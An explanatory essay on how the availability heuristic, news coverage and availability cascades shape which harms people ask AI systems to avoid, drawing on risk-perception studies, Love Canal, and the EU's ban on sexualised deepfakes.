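# How memorable and widely reported dangers shape the harms people ask AI systems to avoid

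## How people tell AI systems what to avoid, and what availability means

The availability heuristic is a mental shortcut in which people judge how frequent or probable something is by how easily examples come to mind. Tversky and Kahneman (1973) named it and reported early experiments on it in *Availability*. The shortcut usually works fairly well because common things tend to be easier to remember than rare ones. It fails when an example is memorable for some other reason, such as being horrifying or receiving a month of newspaper coverage. This matters for AI systems because people often decide what a system should refuse or warn about, and which dangers its developers should test for, without data on how often each harm occurs.

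Suppose a team about to release a chatbot has the budget for only one thorough set of tests before launch, and a second set will have to wait some months. The team could test whether the chatbot gives usable instructions for a weapon that kills many people, or whether it gives subtly wrong medication advice, such as a dose that is safe for an adult but not for a child. Everyone on the team can picture the weapons case, but hardly anyone can name an instance of the medication case, partly because a patient who takes slightly too much of a drug for a month may never find out that the advice was at fault. The team votes to test for weapons first.

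That may well be the right vote, but an outsider can't tell whether the members based it on an estimate of how often each harm happens, on alarm, on a considered view about the worst outcome, or on whatever they had read that week.

### Where human judgement enters

A vote like this is one of the points at which somebody's idea of harm ends up in a system. An earlier one is the harm taxonomy, a structured list of the kinds of harm that a developer, regulator or researcher tracks. The headings its writers choose affect which harms get counted. If "weapons" is a heading and medication errors fall under "other inaccurate information", nobody who uses the list will count medication errors separately, and a year later it will look as if there weren't any.

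Red-teaming means deliberately probing an AI system to find harmful behaviour before others do. The testers' brief may name topics to try or leave the choice to them. When testers choose, recall directly affects what gets tested, because a person given an hour to make the chatbot do something harmful will try what comes to mind. Subtly wrong advice is also harder to recognise. A tester who doesn't know the correct dose of a drug, for example, can't tell when the chatbot has given the wrong one.

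Annotators assign safety labels, which are judgements that a prompt or response is harmful. Developers use these labels to train or test models. Annotators mostly don't choose the topics, but they decide where harm begins, and a model trained on their labels learns from those decisions. A question that mentions explosives looks dangerous at a glance, but a wrong dose is easy to miss in a fluent paragraph that looks helpful.

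Some developers and researchers also run public input processes, in which members of the public help set rules for AI behaviour through surveys, votes or assemblies. The results depend heavily on the elicitation, the procedure for getting people to state their judgements or priorities. Participants who are given an empty box and the question "What should the system never do?" have to search their own memories for answers. Participants who are given a prepared list don't, but the people who wrote the list have already searched their own memories to produce it.

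Finally, developers can have another language model write the labels. Although no person recalls anything at that moment, people wrote the instructions and most of the text from which the labelling model learned. That text has a reporting bias, which is a gap between how often people write about things and how often those things happen.

A harm missing from the taxonomy is likely to be missing from the brief too, so annotators see few examples of it and the test set contains few. This is an inference from how the work is organised, and the evidence on whether it happens in practice is recent and thin. The evidence on recall and judgement goes back half a century, but nearly all of it concerns words, names, diseases and accidents, and none of the experiments described below was about AI.

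### The experiments of 1973

Under Tversky and Kahneman's definition, a person using the availability heuristic need not retrieve any examples. It is enough to sense how easy retrieval would be, much as one can see that a puzzle is hard without solving it. In one study, 28 participants had seven seconds to estimate how many members of a category, such as flowers or Russian novelists, they could list in two minutes. For other categories, they actually listed the members. Across 16 categories, the average estimate and the average number listed correlated at 0.93. People can therefore judge their own recall accurately, but they go wrong when they treat ease of recall as a measure of how common something is in the world.

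To show how judging frequency by ease of recall can mislead people, the two psychologists recorded four lists of 39 names, read at one name every two seconds. Two lists had 19 very famous women and 20 less famous men, and the other two had 19 very famous men and 20 less famous women. Some listeners wrote down every name they could remember. On average, they recalled 12.3 of the 19 famous names but only 8.4 of the 20 less famous ones. Another 99 listeners judged whether their list had more men or more women, and 80 of them wrongly chose the sex with the more famous names.

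That experiment shows the direction of the error but not its size, because the groups were nearly equal and a listener who misjudged 19 against 20 was barely mistaken. A second experiment in the same paper gives a better measure of the size. It asked 152 people whether each of five consonants (K, L, N, R and V) appears more often as the first or the third letter of English words. All five are more common in third place, but it's far easier to think of words by their first letter, and 105 of the 152 favoured first place for most of the letters. The median guess was that first place was twice as common, whereas K actually appears about twice as often in third place. Paying people for accuracy made no difference.

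Many Labs 3, a large project, successfully replicated this result in 2016 with about 2,900 participants. The effect was half a standard deviation, according to FORRT's *Availability*, an entry in an online atlas of replication attempts.

Tversky and Kahneman did not claim that people always judge frequency this way. They noted that people sometimes seem to keep something like a running count, and that people in many laboratory tasks judge relative frequencies quite accurately. Their experiments dealt with things one can count. For an event so unusual that past cases seem irrelevant, they suggested that people build scenarios leading up to it and judge it likely if a compelling one comes easily, but they offered this as speculation, with illustrations and no data. The distinction matters for the chatbot team because medication errors are countable, at least in principle, while a mass-casualty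 attack planned with a chatbot's help is much closer to the second kind of event. The 1973 evidence is weakest for such events, and there may be no true frequency against which to check anyone's estimate.

### Ease of recall and the number of examples recalled

Listeners in the famous-names experiment recalled more of the famous names, and presumably recalled them more easily. Either the number of names recalled or the ease of recall could have driven their judgement. Hertwig, Pachur and Kurzenhäuser (2005), in *Judgments of Risk Frequencies*, pointed out that the original wording fits both, and they split it into two mechanisms. In the first, a person counts the deaths from a given cause that she can recall among her family, friends and acquaintances. In the second, she judges by how fluently the risk comes to mind, which the researchers approximated by how often the word for it appears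 in print.

The difference matters a great deal here because news coverage can obviously affect judgments made through the fluency mechanism but can hardly affect a count of one's own acquaintances. A team member who counted acquaintances might well remember an aunt who had a bad reaction to a prescription, but would be unlikely to remember a friend killed by a chemical weapon.

*Ease of retrieval as information* (Schwarz, Bless, Strack and colleagues, 1991) tested whether people judge themselves by how many examples they recall or by how easily they recall them. Participants were asked to recall either six occasions on which they had behaved assertively, which is easy, or twelve, which is hard, and then to rate their own assertiveness. Those who recalled twelve rated themselves as less assertive than those who recalled six, despite having produced more examples. People who had struggled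 to recall twelve *unassertive* acts even rated themselves as more assertive than people who had struggled to recall twelve assertive ones. The effect disappeared when the experimenters gave participants another explanation for the difficulty, such as music playing in the room. The researchers concluded that people treat the effort of remembering as evidence in itself, so those who struggled to recall assertive acts inferred that they couldn't be very assertive.

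The design is elegant and became very influential, but the finding is now in some doubt. According to Groncki, Beaudry and Sauer, the original groups had only nine or ten people each. When these researchers repeated the experiment in 2021 with 661 participants, they did not get the same result. They also ran three studies about eyewitnesses. In three of the four studies, people did find the harder task harder, but this didn't change their ratings.

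Weingarten and Hutchinson (2017), in *Does Ease Mediate the Ease-of-Retrieval Effect?*, pooled 582 effect sizes from 263 studies and found a medium-sized effect overall. They estimated that felt ease accounted for only a third to a half of the effect, and that publication bias, the tendency of journals to print positive results, could account for up to a third of its size. Replication Index, a blog critical of research practice in social psychology, argued in *Why Are Ease of Retrieval Effects so Hard to Replicate?* (2021) that their correction for publication bias was too small and that such bias could explain the whole literature.

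One failed replication doesn't settle whether the *felt* ease of recall affects people's frequency judgements. But the replication had 661 participants, while the original study used groups of ten. It is safer to conclude that these judgements follow what is available in memory, as the letter experiment shows, and that the separate role of felt ease is in doubt.

This affects what the chatbot team could do about its vote. Suppose the team leader asks everyone to write down twelve ways medication advice can go wrong. If people judge danger by how many examples they list, the exercise should raise their estimate. But if they judge it by how easily examples come to mind, the exercise could backfire, because people who run out of ideas after five may conclude that the danger is small.

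### Vividness, salience and recency

Vividness is how concrete, emotional and easy to picture a harm is. A widely used definition by the psychologists Nisbett and Ross also includes nearness in time, in space or to the senses. Salience is how much a harm stands out at a given moment, for instance after it has been in the news. Recency is how long ago a person last encountered an example. The three often occur together, but not always. A dosing bug that the team fixed last Tuesday is recent but not vivid. A nerve-gas attack from decades ago is still vivid, and it becomes salient again when someone puts it on the first slide of a planning meeting.

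Tversky and Kahneman's best-known illustration, a driver who passes an overturned car and for a while thinks an accident more likely, combines all of them. But a recent event can also make people complacent about larger ones. In their other example of recency, Tversky and Kahneman quote the geographer Kates, who observed that people managing flood plains seemed to treat the floods they had recently lived through as the upper limit of what they should worry about.

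Vividness can also affect judgement without working through memory. Blondé and Girandola (2016), in *Revealing the elusive effects of vividness*, describe an experiment in which photographs changed people's judgements and made the arguments easier to recall, but the better recall did not account for the change. Pooling 43 experiments with 7,575 participants, they found that vivid messages moved attitudes by 0.31 of a standard deviation and intentions by 0.39. These effects are modest and probably somewhat overestimated, since the analysis had to leave out studies that reported a null result without the underlying figures. An earlier review had called the effect "weak if existent at all". The experiments measured persuasion, not estimates of frequency. A gruesome description of a chemical attack might make the team more willing to spend money on preventing one without changing how likely anybody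 thinks it is.

### Judged frequency, worry and priority

In 1882 William Simpson, the medical officer of health for Aberdeen, complained that the public most dreaded the diseases that killed the fewest people. He wrote that measles, whooping cough and scarlet fever were the serious ones, but that people feared them less because they were so common. Hertwig and colleagues quote him at the start of their paper, before narrowing their own subject to judged frequency, which they call one dimension of how people perceive risk. The people of Aberdeen knew that measles was common, though they may have been wrong about how deadly it was. A survey that asked them only which disease was the most widespread would not have shown that their worry was out of line with the deaths.

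Judged frequency is a belief about how often a harm occurs, so one can check it against a base rate, the harm's actual frequency in a stated population or number of uses. Worry is a feeling, and no equivalent figure exists for how much of it is correct. The two affect each other. Tversky and Kahneman suggested that people dwell on extreme outcomes such as air crashes, which makes those outcomes easier to bring to mind and so makes them seem more likely.

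Priority is what a person says should come first, or what gets funded. It can reasonably depend on how bad the harm would be, whether testing could catch it, and whether someone else is already dealing with it. A member of the chatbot team could believe that requests for weapons instructions are extremely rare, not be especially alarmed by them, and still vote to test for them first.

A dramatic harm at the top of somebody's list is therefore not by itself evidence of the availability heuristic. To show that people misjudge frequency, a researcher needs a base rate and a question about frequency alone. Answers to a question like "Which of these harms concerns you most?" could reflect any of the three, and respondents may interpret the question differently.

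### Three views of the vote

Some people think memory and news coverage distort how people judge risk, a view that owes much to a 1978 study of causes of death by Lichtenstein, Slovic and colleagues. They would suspect the team of overrating the danger from weapons and underrating the danger from bad medication advice. Others agree that the news is badly skewed but think people's judgements largely are not. On that view, the team's sense of which harm is more common deserves more trust than its reading habits would suggest. Others would say that priorities shouldn't depend on frequency alone, so a team with perfect figures might still test for weapons first because a single failure could kill many people.

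## The case that memory and news coverage distort judged risk

The best evidence that people misjudge danger in a consistent pattern comes from *Judged Frequency of Lethal Events* (Lichtenstein, Slovic and colleagues, 1978). In the mid-1970s, the researchers asked people in Eugene, Oregon, how often Americans die of each of 41 causes, and compared the answers with official statistics. They concluded that people overestimate how often dramatic deaths occur and underestimate how often undramatic ones do, partly because of news coverage. Many later writers treated this as settled. Kahneman wrote in 2011 that "estimates of causes of death are warped by media coverage". *The perception of dramatic risks* (Pachur, 2024) quotes that line, but its reanalysis of the data came to a different conclusion.

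Causes of death suit this kind of test because governments count them, so researchers can check each answer against a known base rate. The list ranged from smallpox, which had killed nobody in the United States since 1949, to heart disease, which killed about 738,000 people a year. It also included botulism, a rare food poisoning that killed about two people a year, and a few broad categories, such as "all accidents" and "all disease".

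### Judging pairs of causes

In the first experiment, 111 students and 77 members of the League of Women Voters, a civic organisation, compared 106 pairs of causes of death. For each pair, they chose the cause more likely to kill a randomly picked American in the next year and estimated how many times more likely it was. The researchers regarded the League's members as some of the best-informed citizens in town.

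Both groups generally chose correctly when one cause killed at least twice as many people as the other, but they made some very large errors. Stroke killed 85% more people than all accidents combined, yet only 20% of the students and 23% of the League members chose stroke. On average, the students thought accidents killed 25 times as many people as stroke (using a geometric mean, which limits the effect of extreme guesses). Most students thought tornadoes killed more people than asthma, although asthma killed about 20 times as many. Most people in both groups also thought botulism killed more people than lightning, although lightning killed 52 times as many.

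Being well informed helped only a little. League members chose correctly 77% of the time and students 71%. The two groups also made similar errors. The researchers measured how far each pair's judged ratio departed from what its true ratio would predict, and these departures correlated at 0.90 between the groups. If people had been guessing, their errors should have largely cancelled out.

To test whether people are just bad at handling large ratios, the researchers had other students compare pairs of English words and pairs of occupations in the same way. These students were much more accurate, and with words they didn't underestimate large ratios at all. The researchers suggested that exposure explains the difference, since people encounter a huge amount of English every day but have direct experience of very few deaths.

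### Estimating the number of deaths

Comparing two causes of death doesn't show which one a person has misjudged. Someone who says that botulism kills more people than lightning does might be overrating botulism, underrating lightning, or both. So the researchers asked 74 more students to estimate the yearly number of deaths from each cause. To give the students a sense of scale, they gave each group one roughly accurate figure, telling one that motor vehicle accidents killed 50,000 Americans a year and the other that electrocution killed 1,000.

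The reference figure greatly affected the size of the estimates. The group that heard 50,000 gave higher estimates for 34 of the 41 causes, and put homicides at 8,441 a year, compared with 3,691 in the other group. But the figure barely affected how the groups ranked the causes, and their estimates correlated at 0.98 on a logarithmic scale.

The table shows some of the estimates from the group that heard 50,000. The "expected" figure in the fifth column comes from a curve the researchers fitted through all the estimates, so it is the typical estimate for a cause of that frequency. The last column is the number of deaths reported in the local newspaper.

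| Cause | Actual deaths a year | Judged deaths a year | Judged ÷ actual | Judged ÷ expected | Deaths reported in 184 days |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Botulism | 2 | 379 | 190 | 1.97 | 0 |
| Tornado | 90 | 688 | 7.6 | 1.82 | 36 |
| Lightning | 107 | 128 | 1.2 | 0.32 | 1 |
| Flood | 205 | 863 | 4.2 | 1.77 | 4 |
| Asthma | 1,886 | 769 | 0.41 | 0.65 | 1 |
| Fire and flames | 7,380 | 3,814 | 0.52 | 1.62 | 94 |
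| Drowning | 7,380 | 1,989 | 0.27 | 0.85 | 47 |
| Homicide | 18,860 | 8,441 | 0.45 | 2.10 | 278 |
| Suicide | 24,600 | 6,675 | 0.27 | 1.42 | 29 |
| Diabetes | 38,950 | 2,138 | 0.05 | 0.34 | 0 |
| Stroke | 209,100 | 10,668 | 0.05 | 0.54 | 12 |
| Heart disease | 738,000 | 25,900 | 0.04 | 0.49 | 49 |

The estimates contain two errors that are easy to confuse. One, which the researchers called the primary bias, is that participants overestimated small frequencies and underestimated large ones. This group switched from overestimating to underestimating at about 800 deaths a year. Heart disease killed roughly 8,200 times as many people as tornadoes, but participants' estimates implied that it killed only 38 times as many.

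The availability heuristic might explain this flattening. Earlier memory research found that people recall about as many items from a large category as from a small one. People who judge frequency by how many examples come to mind would therefore give estimates that are too close together. But the participants might also have started from a middling number and adjusted too little, which would fit the effect of the reference figure. The primary bias is therefore fairly weak evidence about the role of memory and no evidence about the role of news.

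The error that matters for this view is the other one, the secondary bias, in which participants gave very different estimates for causes that were about equally common. Tornadoes and lightning each killed about 100 people a year, so flattening should have affected them equally, yet participants estimated more than five times as many deaths from tornadoes as from lightning. Fire and drowning killed the same number of people, but participants thought fire killed nearly twice as many.

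Homicide shows why the two errors need separating. Participants guessed less than half the true number of homicide deaths, although writers often cite homicide as a danger that the public overestimates. Their guess was high only relative to the curve, on which the typical guess for a cause that common is about 4,000 deaths. A claim that "people overestimate homicide" based on this study therefore needs the qualifier "compared with other causes of similar frequency".

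Relative to their own curves, both groups also overestimated deaths from floods, car accidents, cancer, and pregnancy and childbirth. They underestimated deaths from diabetes, heart disease, tuberculosis and asthma. The researchers called the overestimated causes sensational and most of the underestimated ones "undramatic, quiet killers". Lightning doesn't fit this pattern very well, because it's a dramatic way to die and both groups underestimated it. They may have done so because lightning usually kills one person at a time, whereas a tornado often kills several.

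That difference is the opposite of what memory experiments with word lists had found, where people judge a word to be *less* frequent when its repetitions come close together. The researchers' explanation was that shock increases when several deaths happen in one place, but not when a word is repeated.

### What the newspaper printed

To see whether the errors matched news coverage, the researchers examined alternate months of the *Eugene Register-Guard*, the local daily, for a year beginning in January 1975. They counted the deaths it reported from each cause over those 184 days and measured the space it gave them, excluding photographs.

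The *Register-Guard* mentioned no deaths from 19 of the 41 causes, including diabetes and breast cancer. Homicide was 23% less frequent than suicide, but the newspaper reported it 9.6 times as often and gave it 5,043 square inches of coverage, compared with 357 for suicide. All diseases together got 727 square inches. In the paired comparisons, about two-thirds of each group had wrongly judged homicide more common than suicide.

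Reported deaths correlated at only 0.33 with actual deaths. They correlated at 0.59 and 0.56 with the two groups' departures from their curves, higher than any of the seven other measures the researchers tried. One of those measures was personal experience. A separate group of 61 people said whether anyone they knew had died of each cause, and their answers correlated at about 0.9 with the overall size of the estimates but at only 0.19 with the departures. This is probably the paper's strongest argument for the view. People seem to have had a decent general sense of how common each kind of death was, and where they went wrong, the newspaper was often unrepresentative.

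The fit between news coverage and judged risk is far from perfect. The *Register-Guard* reported no deaths from botulism or from pregnancy and childbirth, yet participants overestimated both. A few heavily reported causes, such as car accidents and homicide, also strongly influence a correlation across 40 items. The researchers did not attribute every error to the news. Students know few people who have died of a stroke and may know more who have died on the road. Someone who knows a dozen living people with asthma may also underestimate how many people it kills, because it rarely kills those who have it.

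Still, ignorance alone would not easily explain the errors. Two rather different groups shared them, and they were skewed towards heavily reported causes. They also persisted when the researchers warned participants about media publicity and asked them to correct for it.

A companion study by Combs and Slovic (1979) found a similar skew in another newspaper. *Charting Death*, an online project about mortality and the news, quotes their finding that there were about three times as many articles about homicides as about all diseases, and that the homicide articles were more than twice as long as those reporting deaths from diseases and accidents. According to the same passage, diseases killed almost 1,000 times as many people as homicide. The ratio in the 1978 figures is about 92, so the larger number looks like an error, but coverage was far out of proportion to deaths either way.

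### Coverage since the 1970s

Later counts agree with those from one or two local newspapers in the 1970s, which alone would be weak evidence about news in general. In *Reporting on Risk*, Singer and Endreny found essentially no relationship between the number of news stories about a hazard and the number of deaths it caused. Hazards that attracted many stories in 1960 also tended to attract many in 1984. Singer and Endreny attributed the mismatch between coverage and deaths to a preference for accidents that kill five or more people at once, which fits the contrast between tornadoes and lightning.

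Media Bias Detector's *Death in the news* describes how Isch, a doctoral student at the University of Pennsylvania, compared monthly American death counts for fourteen risks with articles from several major newspapers between 1999 and 2020. According to CSSLab's *Mortality risks blog*, he found that the news amplified sensational risks, such as terrorism and homicide, and underrepresented chronic diseases, which contribute to 70% of American deaths.

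The most recent count is *Does the news reflect what we die from?* (October 2025), from Our World in Data, a website that collects statistics on large global problems. It covers the twelve leading causes of death in the United States in 2023, plus homicide, drug overdoses and terrorism. Together these fifteen causes accounted for 76% of American deaths that year. The researchers used the Media Cloud database to search the *New York Times*, the *Washington Post* and the Fox News website for articles on each cause, then calculated each cause's share of all the matching articles.

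Heart disease caused 29% of the deaths but received 2.8% of the coverage in the *New York Times*. Homicide caused less than 1% of the deaths, but its share of the coverage was 43 times its share of deaths. Terrorism killed 16 people in the United States that year, and its share of the coverage was more than 18,000 times its share of deaths. Homicide and terrorism together took up more than half the coverage.

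These ratios depend on what counts as an article about a cause of death. Acisu (2025), in a methods document also called *Does the news reflect what we die from?*, explains that an article had to contain the relevant terms more than once, which removed most obituaries and passing remarks. The terrorism search also picked up articles about terrorism in foreign conflicts, but the death count included only American deaths. Because 2023 was the year of the Hamas attack on Israel, the 18,000 is surely too high as a measure of how American newspapers treat American deaths. The homicide searches included words like "assault" and "shooting", which will have caught many articles about incidents in which nobody died.

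The heart disease figure is harder to dismiss because the count included articles about prevention and underlying causes, such as high blood pressure, as well as reports of deaths. Acisu also repeated the searches on more than 200 American news sources and found a similar distribution.

Our World in Data doesn't think newspapers should cover causes of death in proportion to how many people they kill. Nearly 2,000 Americans die of heart disease every day, so a newspaper that did this would repeat the same story daily, and few people would keep buying it.

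### From event to estimate

On this view, these findings form a causal chain. Suppose a tornado kills eight people in Kansas, and a woman in Oregon reads about it in the newspaper. Months later, a researcher asks her how many Americans tornadoes kill in a year. She recalls the report easily, so she gives a high number. A man who lived one street away from her died of diabetes the same week as the tornado, but newspapers didn't report his death, so she has much less to base an estimate on when the researcher asks about diabetes.

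The evidence for this chain is uneven. Several studies over five decades have compared deaths with news coverage using different methods, and there is little doubt that coverage is not proportional to deaths. The evidence that what readers remember affects their estimates comes mainly from experiments like Tversky and Kahneman's, which used names and letters.

The link between newspaper coverage and readers' memory is the weakest part of the case. Lichtenstein and colleagues didn't check what their estimators had read or could recall. The closest they came was having the 61 people in the separate group rate how often they had heard about deaths from each cause in the media. Those ratings agreed only moderately with the newspaper count, even though the instructions had emphasised newspapers. Our World in Data measured deaths and articles, but not people's memory or judgement.

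The 1978 study measured how news coverage related to actual deaths, then found a correlation between coverage and the errors in people's estimates. It did not change what anyone read, so it can't show that coverage produced the errors. Newspapers print what readers find gripping, and people may remember gripping deaths wherever they hear of them, so drama could cause both the coverage and the misjudgement. Dramatic dangers would still be overrated, as the view holds, but the remedies would differ, because reading less news wouldn't help someone who remembers tornadoes more easily anyway.

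Opinion surveys on crime give some further support. According to Our World in Data, most Americans said that crime had risen over the previous year in 23 of the 27 Gallup surveys held since 1993, a period in which crime rates fell a lot. This is a mistake about frequency, and it's hard to see how people in so many places could have made it based on what they saw where they live. In a 2024 Pew Research Center survey, 33% of people who often got local crime news were extremely concerned about crime affecting them or their families, compared with 10% of those who rarely did. But this survey measured worry rather than judged frequency, and people who live among a lot of crime have good reason both to worry and to follow the news about it.

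### Predictions for lists of AI harms

At the end of the 1978 paper, the researchers guessed that the same errors "may even be amplified" for hazards without adequate statistics, such as nuclear waste disposal and research on recombinant DNA. Many AI harms also lack such statistics. Nobody publishes a yearly table of wrong doses suggested by chatbots, for example, so a person who overrates one AI harm and underrates another may never find data to correct her estimates.

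If memory and news coverage distort judged risk, someone asked to list the harms an AI system should avoid will start with those reported as events with a date and a victim. Subtly wrong medication advice will come late or not at all, because it rarely makes the news. A single failure that hurts a thousand people will also seem more common than a thousand separate failures that hurt one person each.

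Estimates of frequency are also likely to be too close together. Suppose a chatbot gives a thousand wrong doses for every serious request for help with a weapon. A team relying on memory might put the ratio at ten to one, or even think the weapon requests are more common. If the question mentions a figure, such as the number of fraud attempts per month, that figure will raise or lower all the estimates but leave their order mostly unchanged. This is a reason to trust people's rankings of harms somewhat more than their numbers, though the rankings will still contain the secondary bias.

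The view also implies that agreement between people is poor evidence that they are right. The students and the League members agreed closely but made the same mistakes. A developer who asks fifty people to list harms and finds the same five at the top may have learned only that all fifty follow the same news. Recruiting people of different politics might not help much, since Our World in Data found that Fox News and the *New York Times* divided their coverage among causes of death in much the same way. Expertise doesn't fully protect against the problem either. Lichtenstein and colleagues warned that experts who rely on their own experience and memory may make the same errors. This could apply to safety researchers, who have probably read more about AI attacks than almost anyone.

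The best test would compare two AI harms that occur equally often, one heavily reported and the other hardly at all, as in the comparison of tornadoes and lightning. If people estimate similar frequencies for both, that would be evidence against the view that news coverage distorts judged risk, at least for AI. The test requires two AI harms whose frequencies have been counted, and these may be hard to find.

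## Availability cascades: how repetition and social pressure spread a belief about danger

People learn about most dangers from each other as well as from the news, and a belief about a danger can grow stronger as it spreads. Kuran and Sunstein (1999), in *Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation*, called this process an availability cascade. When someone expresses alarm and others repeat it, each repetition makes the danger easier to bring to mind. The danger then seems more plausible, so more people repeat the alarm.

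Kuran, an economist, and Sunstein, a legal scholar, supported their theory with case histories, which are weaker evidence than the experiments on individual judgement. They chose cases that illustrated the theory well, and joked in a footnote that these would persuade readers through the availability heuristic.

Many people can become alarmed at once without a cascade. Earthquake insurance purchases rise sharply after a quake and then fall as memories fade, as Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein (1980) noted in *Facts vs. Fears*, but each buyer may be reacting only to the quake. Kuran and Sunstein reserve the term "cascade" for cases in which alarmed people frighten others, who then frighten more people.

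### Inferring danger from other people's concern

In an informational cascade, people who know little about a danger judge it by how worried others seem. Suppose a member of a chatbot team reads an article about chatbots and explosives, and tells her colleagues that this is now a serious problem. A second member knows nothing about it and takes her word. A third is sceptical at first, but starts to worry because two colleagues are worried. By the time the fifth member hears about it, four people agree, and she thinks they are unlikely to be wrong, even though they are all relying on the same article.

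Everyone on the team has acted reasonably, since checking takes time and colleagues often do know something. Kuran and Sunstein argue that such a cascade requires most people to have little reliable information of their own and to differ in how easily they are persuaded. Otherwise, they would all change their minds at once. The resulting belief can be widespread but fragile, because so little information supports it. A cascade can also stay within one group, such as a circle of activists.

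### Voicing concern to avoid censure

In a reputational cascade, people express concern, or hide their doubts, because they want approval or fear criticism. A team member who thinks medication errors do more harm than weapons requests may keep quiet to avoid seeming unconcerned about mass murder. If the team votes by a show of hands, the result may overstate how alarmed its members are.

People sometimes claim to be more worried about a danger than they are, even before anyone has pressured them. An official who thinks a chemical spill is harmless may still call it worrying, in case the public later decides it was dangerous. Kuran and Sunstein call this reputational insurance.

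The two kinds of cascade usually occur together, and each strengthens the other. When the official pretends to be worried, people who hear her take her worry as evidence of danger. They may suspect that some officials exaggerate, but they don't allow for it enough. As sceptics hear fewer people voice doubts, some begin to think they have missed something obvious.

The same pressures can also hide a serious danger. If people treat anyone who warns about a risk as a fanatic, those who privately agree may say nothing.

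### People who promote an alarm on purpose

Kuran and Sunstein use the term "availability entrepreneurs" for people who try to start a cascade to advance a cause. Environmental groups publicise disasters to win stricter rules, and companies publicise enormous damages awards to win limits on lawsuits. Many of these people, perhaps most, believe what they say, since they rely on the availability heuristic as much as anyone else.

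One of the paper's examples is Alar, a chemical that American growers sprayed on apples. In 1989 the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, extrapolated from early rodent tests to estimate that one in 4,200 exposed preschool children would develop cancer. The television programme *60 Minutes* presented the claim in front of a picture of an apple with a skull and crossbones. The council had planned to repeat its message in so many outlets that consumers couldn't avoid it.

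The Environmental Protection Agency first put the risk at one in 111,000 and later at one in 250,000. But demand for apples had collapsed before the agency announced the first figure, and the manufacturer stopped selling Alar in the United States that year. A United Nations panel concluded that Alar wasn't dangerous to people. Kuran and Sunstein regard the alarm as excessive, though they cite two authors who maintained that the science behind it was solid.

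### The recombinant DNA debate

An alarm can also grow against the wishes of the people who first raised it. In the 1970s, scientists working on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms, warned the public of a remote risk of contamination by the new organisms. According to Slovic and colleagues, leaders in the field soon regretted the warning.

Slovic and colleagues quoted a 1978 account by Rosenberg, who recalled that people at first praised the scientists who raised the dangers for their sense of responsibility. The debate then became heated, and the most frightening scenarios got the most publicity. Many people forgot that the dangers were hypothetical, and eventually they vilified the scientists. Slovic and colleagues concluded that merely discussing an unlikely hazard may make it easier to remember and imagine, and therefore seem riskier, whatever the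 evidence indicates.

In this case, people had no disaster to remember, only a set of scenarios. This fits Tversky and Kahneman's speculation that people judge unusual events by how easily they can construct a compelling story. But Rosenberg's account is an anecdote. A survey from before and after the warning would be much better evidence that discussion raised the perceived risk. Researchers who publish hypothetical AI dangers could also raise perceived risk, including when their warnings are justified.

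### Love Canal

Kuran and Sunstein's most detailed example is Love Canal, a neighbourhood in Niagara Falls, New York. Between 1942 and 1953, the Hooker Chemical Company dumped more than 21,000 tons of chemical waste in an abandoned canal there. It then covered the waste with dirt and sold the site to the local school board for one dollar. The city built a school and houses around it. In 1976, after several unusually wet years, the canal overflowed, and the local newspaper began to report residents' fears.

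The EPA found contamination in early 1978 but reported that the levels weren't threatening. That June, a resident named Lois Gibbs read the newspaper's reports and began going door to door. She later told her neighbours to report every possible symptom, even a few extra pimples, to doctors and officials. The health department gave residents test results without explaining them. Kuran and Sunstein argue that residents instead formed their views from the press and from each other, as in an informational cascade.

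In August 1978, the state health commissioner declared an emergency and recommended that pregnant women and children under two leave temporarily. Residents asked why it was safe for everyone else to stay. Within weeks the governor, who was in a close race for re-election, agreed to move 239 families. When new studies reported very high rates of miscarriage and disease, anyone who questioned them risked being accused of a cover-up. Other scientists discredited those studies two years later.

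In 1980 somebody leaked a study that found abnormal chromosomes in 11 of 36 residents, and the *New York Times* put it on the front page before other scientists had reviewed it. A panel appointed by the governor did not endorse any of the reports of serious illness, but this made little difference. In May, residents held two EPA officials hostage, and the next day President Carter ordered the relocation of another 700 families. Later that year Congress passed the Superfund law to pay for cleaning up hazardous waste sites, and by 1994 it had allocated $13.6 billion for this.

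Kuran and Sunstein wrote in 1999 that nobody had proved that the contamination ever posed a significant risk. They thought the government could have saved far more lives by spending the money on problems such as smoking, which killed about 400,000 Americans a year.

### Later evidence on Love Canal

New York State had by then begun to trace more than 6,000 former residents. *Mortality among Former Love Canal Residents* (Gensburg, Pantea and colleagues, 2008) reported 725 deaths between 1979 and 1996, about 4% more than expected from rates in the rest of the state outside New York City. The difference could have been due to chance. Deaths from injuries were 41% higher than expected, and nearly twice the expected number among women. The researchers couldn't rule out psychological stress or direct effects of the chemicals. If stress was the cause, alarm about Love Canal may have contributed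 to the harm.

*Cancer Incidence among Former Love Canal Residents* (Gensburg, Pantea et al., 2009) found 5% fewer cancers than expected, a difference that could be due to chance. Bladder and kidney cancers were 44% and 48% more common than expected, but there were too few cases to rule out chance. The paper also notes that one early study reporting chromosome damage had no control group, and that a better-designed comparison found no excess damage.

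The results for births were less reassuring. *Reproductive outcomes among former Love Canal residents, Niagara Falls, New York* (Austin et al., 2011) found that women living near the canal were significantly more likely to give birth prematurely than women elsewhere in the state.

The state's research didn't settle the argument over Love Canal. Reason's *Love Canal, Three Decades Later* concluded from it that former residents were not especially prone to early death, cancer or birth defects. *Former Residents Gather for 30th Anniversary of Love Canal Emergency Declaration* (Scott, 2008) reported that Gibbs called the state's work a "final whitewash" and that another former resident complained that it had left many people out. Clapp was more cautious in *The Love Canal Story Is Not Finished* (2009), pointing out that nobody could measure exposure before 1978 and that many people in the mortality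 study were still fairly young when it ended.

The residents had also left, so their health over the next two decades can't show what would have happened if they had stayed. An alarm that leads to an evacuation therefore removes some of the evidence about whether the evacuation was necessary. The worst claims of 1978 to 1980 look greatly exaggerated, but the finding on premature births makes it hard to argue that the site was harmless.

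### AI-generated sexual imagery

The spread of AI-generated sexual imagery resembles these cases, and it led to a change in the law. Tools that digitally undress people in photographs have been spreading since 2017, according to Entrevue's *Sexual Deepfakes* (2026). But the first bans under the European Union's AI Act, which came into force in February 2025, didn't mention sexual imagery. Malay Mail's *EU regulators detail eight harmful AI practices to be banned* (2025) lists eight banned practices, including social scoring and emotion detection at work.

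Grok, the chatbot on the social network X, then briefly let users make sexualised images of real people, including one of the Swedish deputy prime minister in a bikini. The EU introduced its ban after international outrage over these images, according to UA.News' *EU ban on sexualized deepfakes takes effect*, which cites a Politico report. Negotiators for the member states and the European Parliament had reached a provisional deal by 8 May 2026, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *EU bodies agree ban on ‘nudification’ apps* (2026). The law came into force on 27 July, and the ban has applied since 2 December.

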